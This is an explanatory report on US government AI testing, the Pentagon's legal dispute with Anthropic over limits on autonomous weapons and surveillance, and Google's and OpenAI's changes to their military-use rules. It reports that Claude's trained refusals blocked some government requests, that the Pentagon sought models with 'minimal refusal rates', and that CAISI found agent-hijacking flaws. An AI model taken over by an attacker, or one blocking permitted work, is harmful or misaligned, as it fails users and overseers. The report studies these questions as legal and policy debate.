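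The pause did not stop all publication. NIST's list of the centre's work includes an evaluation of GLM-5.2, which came out a week after the Journal's report, and one of GLM-5.3, from August. It also includes new guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do. Both GLM models are Chinese and open-weight, so CAISI could test them without confidential access from a company. The pause may have mainly affected reports about American models, which outsiders have the least opportunity to test before release.

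The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described secret safety measures that officials were developing with AI companies, and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. The companies were also proposing ideas to keep their federal contracts. In October, two Democratic senators asked officials about industry influence on the framework, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

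The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project reached an agreement with the administration in September over a freedom-of-information lawsuit, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later declined to hand over key documents. Congress could require disclosure by law, though Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported in late September that House Speaker Mike Johnson had promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

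The White House published a separate set of promises that month, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The plan is voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

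CAISI lost much of its independence. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Fall's predecessor had lasted only days. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

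ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes an informal version of the same arrangement. Critics feared that the White House could change or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

### Whether security displaced civilian safety

The United States cut work on fairness and AI-generated content, and Britain decided to stop focusing on bias. These changes support the view that the turn to security pushed out civilian concerns, but the timing makes it doubtful that defence agencies were the cause. The NSA and the Pentagon joined TRAINS while the US institute still worked on social harms, and GCHQ's director was advising the British taskforce before its successor tested career advice for bias. The US cuts followed the arrival of an administration that opposed such work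 on political grounds.

On the opposite reading, the turn to national security preserved government AI testing. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI but kept the institute that had grown out of Biden's policy, and its usefulness to national security probably helped it survive. Its funding did not increase. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, and ABC News gives the same annual figure for late 2026. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of some $80 million a year. The British institute was already well funded before it changed its name, so the change cannot explain its resources.

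There is better evidence that security expertise improved the tests. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department. The filter sorted harmful from harmless conversations with 96% accuracy in early tests. The agency knew which questions were worrying, and Anthropic could use that knowledge without publishing it. A month later OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two flaws in its ChatGPT agent that together could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, so ordinary users benefited even though CAISI's mandate now stressed national security.

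Both examples come from the companies that received the help, and companies have little reason to publicise findings they ignored. Outsiders cannot see how many of the reported 40 evaluations uncovered serious problems, or whether developers fixed them before release. They also cannot check what the White House framework requires, where the threshold for covered models lies, or how often the NSA withholds results. Even in Britain, the public cannot verify how severe most of the dozens of reported vulnerabilities are.

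The institutes' effect on armed forces is hard to trace. TRAINS shows Pentagon staff early on what new models can do, and this could lead them to reject an unreliable system or adopt a powerful one sooner. No published test result is known to have changed a military decision. Military influence on the institutes is easier to document, because the June 2026 order gave the head of a Defense Department agency a say over which findings reach civilian developers and researchers.

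## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In early 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. The department wanted a contract that permitted all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It won one case in August and lost the other in September.

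### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. That July its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, which the two sides mostly did not dispute, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

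Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial policy. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

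In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic kept the two limits but agreed to drop most of its restrictions, so military demand did change the company's commitment. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

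Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes new things possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said the proposals were based on knowledge of how the models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. But the company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values, a reason that would still apply if a later Claude became reliable enough for combat.

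### The Maduro operation

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Claude in the operation through Palantir, a defence software company that partners with Anthropic. Claude's role is not public, but the reports led to an argument over whether Anthropic had objected.

Lin's order discusses a dispute over a military operation that it does not name but that press accounts linked to the Maduro raid. Michael said an Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. The government's file does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, thought the use wrong or illegal, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the Pentagon took any action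 against Anthropic, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

Lin gave the episode little weight because an employee had only asked a question. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) took it more seriously. It described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation, and held that this dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Yet Michael's own memorandum called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. The episode is therefore no evidence that Anthropic's limits kept Claude out of an operation, though it gives some support to the Pentagon's complaint that the limits could cause arguments at a bad time.

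### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and indispensable to it.

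Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the US military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In an earlier order in the case, from March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) gave examples of the effects. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defence contractor. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* repeated that the company supported every lawful national security use apart from the two exceptions.

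The formal determinations are dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. No American company had received this label before. The Pentagon's chief information officer soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost throughout the transition.

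Meanwhile, the government kept dealing with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for defensive cybersecurity. News reports in the court file indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

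### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws that send challenges to different courts. Each law lets officials exclude a supplier to reduce "supply chain risk", though the two laws define that risk differently. Each also requires a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

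| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise *subverting* a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise *manipulating* a product |
| Effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise *degrade* the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise *manipulate* the product |
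| Court | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Outcome | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 covers the Pentagon's national security systems and dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised computer industry would let hostile code and counterfeit parts into military systems. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more broadly. Under it, agencies must normally give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but an agency head can postpone both for an urgent national security interest.

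### Why Judge Lin set the designation aside

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's actions with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Her final ruling in August went further, holding that the designation did not fit section 3252, that officials had skipped required steps, and that the government had violated the constitutional rights to free speech and due process.

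Lin read the statute's terms "sabotage", "maliciously introduce" and "subvert" as referring to covert acts. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them over several months. The Pentagon replied that a company so opposed to its views might one day secretly poison a model. Lin saw nothing in the record to support inferring a risk of sabotage from stubborn bargaining. She reasoned that the statute would no longer limit the defence secretary at all if a supplier became a potential adversary by asking awkward questions.

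The government's technical case had also narrowed during the lawsuit. In his four-page memorandum of 2 March, the main justification for the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of combat. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to a deployed model. Claude does not change after delivery, and a new version has to replace the old one entirely, after the Pentagon and cloud providers have tested it. The government did not contest this evidence. It argued instead that Anthropic could alter a future version before delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its only concern specific to Anthropic was whether it could trust the company.

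Officials had also taken shortcuts. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it himself. Congress requires a discussion of less intrusive measures, but the letters to its committees did not include one. The supporting documents came after Hegseth's public announcement, which suggested to Lin that officials had written them to justify a decision already made.

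Lin's ruling on free speech depended on the government's motive. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government could then show that it would have acted the same way without them. The memorandum included a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without commenting publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had existed for about two years without anyone calling them a supply chain risk, and the accusation first appeared after the dispute became public. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a hearing before the designation, because it had shown no emergency.

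Lin ruled for Anthropic on other points but rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the company welcomed the decision and said it wanted to work productively with the government.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

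The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation under section 4713. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation.

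The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude and openly describes, and did not need to believe that the company was plotting anything. Claude refuses to help make biological or nuclear weapons, for example, and learns a "constitution" of principles such as respect for privacy. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Together with the dispute over the overseas operation, this gave the Pentagon "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. "Manipulate" therefore has to include limits that a supplier builds into its product openly and without malice, if they might stop the product from working as the customer intends.

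The statute's wording partly supports this reading. Section 4713 refers to "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary, and "manipulate" is a more neutral word than "subvert". But courts often read a general term in light of the specific ones before it, and here "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements described different threats. The broad reading is also hard to limit, because nearly every commercial AI model has some trained refusals. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026), published by a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns that contractors now face more uncertainty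 about what counts as a risk.

The judges also disagreed with Lin about the evidence. One of the refusals in the record came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025 instead of the government version. Lin treated that refusal as a problem that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix. The D.C. Circuit majority saw Claude's refusals as a reason to doubt that it would perform when needed. Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model does not resolve this concern, because a model can refuse a request because of its training alone.

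On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The two courts disagreed partly because they were judging different actions. Lin considered the designation together with a government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, while the D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Yet Hegseth made both formal determinations on the same day in the same dispute, so the courts also differed over why he acted.

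The majority and Lin also disagreed about due process. The majority found it enough that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly, explained its reasons and then let the company contest them. Lin had drawn on the D.C. Circuit's own August decision about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. In that case, the court required notice before the listing unless the government could show a particular need for urgency. The Pentagon reaffirmed Anthropic's designation on 3 June, after the company had the chance to contest it, and Anthropic filed a second petition as a precaution, according to Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

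Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's position, so the summary evidently omits the word "not".

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, in which all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit would reconsider the panel's decision. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed pro-executive rulings.

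Until then, each ruling governs a different part of the dispute. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Lin's ruling prevents the agencies she named from carrying out the president's ban. Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic is unlawful, and the government conceded in court that no statute had authorised it.

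It is less clear what a defence contractor may still do with Claude. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists the Justice Department's assurances to Lin about section 3252. Contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could use a generally licensed copy to write software for a national security system. The designation that remains in force rests on section 4713, which these assurances did not address.

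### What "all lawful uses" permits

Under an "all lawful uses" clause, a customer may use a model for anything the law permits at the time. The law places few limits on autonomous weapons. No treaty bans them as a class, although states have discussed one at the United Nations for years. International humanitarian law restricts how an army uses them, but no American statute requires a person to approve each attack.

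The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise this judgment beforehand, when they choose where, when and against what to activate the weapon, so the directive does not require someone to approve every strike. It also calls for realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts.

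Suppose the army connects the hiker detector to Claude and a loitering drone. The detector marks people on a hillside, Claude decides which of them are enemy fighters, and the drone attacks without human approval. Anthropic's terms would prohibit this. The 2023 directive would allow it if senior officials approved the project before formal development and again before the army fielded it. They would consider whether the system could be used lawfully, how reliable it was, and how operators could stop it if it failed. Some systems, including supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles, do not need this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

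The directive is an internal policy, so the department's leaders can rewrite or cancel it. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes within 30 days and to report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves, but has not required its own consent to changes. An "all lawful uses" clause could therefore permit more next year than it does today, even if the contract stays the same. Whether breaking a directive makes a use unlawful is also debatable. An officer who ignored it could face discipline, but a supplier might struggle to show that the military had breached a clause that mentions only the law.

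American surveillance law has a different gap. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and in 2018 the Supreme Court applied that rule to phone companies' records of a customer's movements. But government agencies have bought location histories and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and courts have not settled how far this is legal. An analyst working by hand could follow only a few people through such records, while a model like Claude could link the records into profiles of millions, even if each purchase was lawful. American law does not define "mass surveillance", which is why Anthropic wanted a contractual limit and also why the Pentagon could object that the limit was vague. The Pentagon's own procedures for intelligence on Americans need the attorney general's approval, but no court has to approve a change to them.

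Congress could turn either limit into law. The usual route is the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets the Pentagon's policy and spending. The bill for fiscal year 2027 was still before Congress in early December 2026.

### The case for leaving limits to the government

The Pentagon's argument starts with who should control the armed forces. Voters elect the president who commands them, and Congress controls their money and can change the law, but nobody elects the executives of an AI company. When Anthropic attaches conditions to a model that officers use in war, its lawyers and managers gain influence over operations for which they will never answer to the public. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant the offer as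 flexibility, but an officer under fire would have to wait for a private company to respond.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

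The other part of the Pentagon's case is reliability of supply. Commanders plan around their equipment and need it to do what they expect. Claude's trained principles make this harder to guarantee. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes government lawyer Eric Hamilton on the fear that Anthropic might go beyond objecting and "manipulate the software". Even without such interference, nobody can test a language model on every request it might receive. Anthropic's main argument strengthens the Pentagon's case, because if Claude is too unpredictable to be trusted with a weapon, the Pentagon can reasonably worry that it will also refuse requests unpredictably.

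A targeting system may combine one company's model with maps, sensors and software from several others. If each supplier imposed its own ethical terms, officers would have to follow several sets of private rules that might conflict, and a dispute with one subcontractor could delay the whole system.

These are good reasons to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to punish the company. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many. The Pentagon argues that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but Lin noted that existing regulations already address subcontractor risks and that the file contained no explanation of why they were inadequate. The D.C. Circuit's broader view of supply chain risk strengthens the Pentagon's argument because it treats the restrictions themselves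 as the danger.

### The case for limits set by suppliers

A developer often knows best where its own model fails. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare rests partly on tests of how Claude behaves in unusual cases, and an error by the model could kill civilians or the army's own soldiers. The limit resembles the speed and load limits that aircraft makers publish. An air force that exceeds those accepts the risk of a crash. But an aircraft maker seldom forbids the air force to take that risk, and the Pentagon runs its own tests on Claude before using it. Those tests might show that a later model was good enough for a use that the contract still prohibited.

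A limit on surveillance needs a different defence, because Claude can probably already sort through records about Americans. The argument is that the law lags behind the technology and that a supplier can refuse to help until legislators catch up. The people at risk are citizens rather than the Pentagon's soldiers, and they would have little chance of discovering that an agency had profiled them. Secrecy also makes it hard for courts to correct such a practice. If the supplier refused, an official who wanted the surveillance would have to find a willing company or build the model in-house, which would at least take time and involve more people who might object.

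Anthropic had support from former military leaders as well as technologists. Fifteen outside briefs backed the company in the D.C. Circuit, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers and another from former defence secretary Leon Panetta and the Institute for Security and Technology. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google also filed one.

Limits set by suppliers still have serious weaknesses. Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was respecting its terms, so the limits depended on the good faith of officials who disliked them. A company can also drop its own limits when a contract is valuable enough, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions in these negotiations. One supplier's limit stops a military only if the others set the same limit, and Hegseth said the Pentagon's other suppliers had raised no such concerns. No public document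 shows that the Pentagon gave up an autonomous weapon or a surveillance programme because Anthropic refused, or that it had planned to use Claude for either.

### The case for Congress

Legislation would address the strongest objection to each side. Congress has the democratic authority that a company lacks, and a statute, unlike a directive, would bind future defence secretaries until Congress changed it. It would also apply to every supplier, so a company that refused a dangerous use would not lose the business to a less careful competitor. Congress could also close the gap on surveillance by requiring a warrant before agencies buy or analyse sensitive data about Americans, whereas Anthropic's contractual limit affected only Claude.

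But Congress is slow, and military AI changes within months. A law that required a person to approve each strike might prevent a ship from defending itself against a swarm of missiles, while a law with enough exceptions to allow that might add little to Directive 3000.09. Members of Congress would also need classified information to know whether the Pentagon was complying. And a majority might choose to permit what Anthropic wanted to forbid. Anthropic could still decline to sell, but it could no longer argue that its limits were only a stopgap until Congress acted.

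If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands after the rehearing, a supplier that insists on its own limits risks more than the contract under negotiation, because the Pentagon can also exclude it from work for other defence contractors. Companies that want military customers would then have a strong reason to accept "all lawful uses" from the start.

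## How Google and OpenAI changed their rules on military use

Google and OpenAI used to publish rules against military uses of their AI. OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. By the end of April 2026, both companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, the condition that Anthropic refused. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, accepted it too.

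### Project Maven and Google's pledges of 2018

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The project used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles and people, and the results could help officers choose targets. Google was one of the suppliers.

In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). In response, Google said it would not renew the contract. It published its AI principles days later (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*).

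In those principles, Google promised not to design or deploy weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue, so it could still have sold an army rescue team a system for detecting hikers.

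It is less clear whether the pledge would have ruled out Maven itself. Software that labels vehicles in a video does not injure anyone, but the pledge also covered technology meant to "directly facilitate" injury, and Maven's output fed into targeting. The pledge is even harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose principal purpose is rarely to hurt people. The protest made Google give up the contract, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

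### The old and new wording

| Subject | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google on weapons | No weapons or other technology mainly meant to injure people (2018) | No specific rule (February 2025) |
| Google on surveillance | None that violates "internationally accepted norms" (2018) | No specific rule (February 2025) |
| OpenAI on military use | No use for "military and warfare" (until 10 January 2024) | No specific rule |
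| OpenAI on weapons | No "weapons development" (until 10 January 2024) | Users must not "develop or use weapons" |

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google replaced its list of banned applications with a promise of "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and respect for international law and human rights. Google also said it would keep checking whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. A manager who wanted to sell targeting software previously had to show that it fell outside the 2018 weapons ban, but now only has to show that the benefits are large enough.

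Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the change, gave two main reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology that countless organisations use, and "democracies should lead in AI development" amid a global competition for leadership.

OpenAI did not announce its change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) found the change on a policy page that the company said it had rewritten for clarity. The new weapons rule was wider in that it covered using weapons as well as developing them. But Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked with OpenAI researchers on the risks of military use, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, suggested that it left OpenAI free to support command systems as long as it did not work on the weapons themselves.

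An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had rewritten its rules to let its Defense Department work proceed, amid confusion over whether that work violated them. The reported reason is good evidence that military demand changed the commitment.

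OpenAI then moved closer to combat. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that the company was seeking military customers by October 2024. In December, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, which makes military drones and software. *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (Axios, 2024) describes a plan to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data to help "detect, assess and respond" to hostile drones. Responding can mean shooting down a drone, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against using weapons, even though the drone has no crew.

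By October 2025, OpenAI's policy required the company's approval for any national security use, according to ConductAtlas' *Usage policies*. Like Google, OpenAI had replaced a public ban with private, case-by-case decisions.

### The 2025 contracts and GenAI.mil

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that xAI won its contract soon after an update caused its chatbot, Grok, to produce racist and antisemitic comments.

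The Intercept sued for the contract records under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) shows that the deals involved much more than selling software. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, along with data for testing their models on military tasks.

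The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their upcoming models. Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this a conflict of interest. The Pentagon has reason to ask developers, who know their unreleased models best, but it also needs advice from people with no financial interest in selling AI.

All four contracts mention refining models for "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, argues that such terms cast doubt on the companies' later promises about autonomous weapons. However, the phrase can also refer to unarmed vehicles or software, so it does not prove that any company agreed to build a weapon.

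The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its AI platform for more than three million troops, civilian staff and contractors, in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI accepted an "all lawful uses" clause and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would tolerate the deal. It accepted the clause in February 2026 but offered the same ChatGPT that the public uses, with its usual refusals.

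*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok did not reach the platform until 31 August. Both are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon expected staff to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic expired. The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced three "red lines" that ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claimed the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

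xAI had reached its own agreement earlier that month. Google followed on 27 April by amending its existing contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google's terms are public only through press reports, and even less of xAI's contract has come out.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | All lawful uses |
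| Autonomous weapons | Not to direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | No published limit |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, even with bought data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | No published limit |
| Safety settings | OpenAI keeps control, by its own account | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Terms unpublished |

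Google's limits look weaker than OpenAI's. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites a report that the contract gives the company no "right to control or veto" what the government does. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine its assurances.

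Even the published part of OpenAI's contract allows more than the company's red lines suggest. The limit on weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require human approval of each strike, so the clause does not prohibit all autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they exist today, even if the Pentagon later loosens them. But the published text gives the directive's date only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control has no date, so a government lawyer could read it as referring to whatever policy is in force at the time.

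The surveillance limit is stronger. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The law may well allow such tracking, so the contract goes further than the law. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Because the wording uses "intentionally" and "deliberate", it still doesn't cover information about Americans that the military collects while watching someone else.

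The surveillance wording also resembles what Anthropic had sought. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. By then the Pentagon had announced agreements covering classified networks with eight companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the terms of these agreements beyond "lawful operational use".

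### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, also from September 2026, describes a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, that called for the company to test and refine "Mission Models", which it defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February.

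OpenAI says the document with this clause was a Pentagon draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation. Within days, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

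The signatures prove that both sides agreed to some version of P00003, but not necessarily this one. OpenAI's account is plausible because officials can release the wrong draft, and the company would take a large risk by denying a clause that a court might later make public. Its account also implies that the Pentagon did ask for models that rarely refuse.

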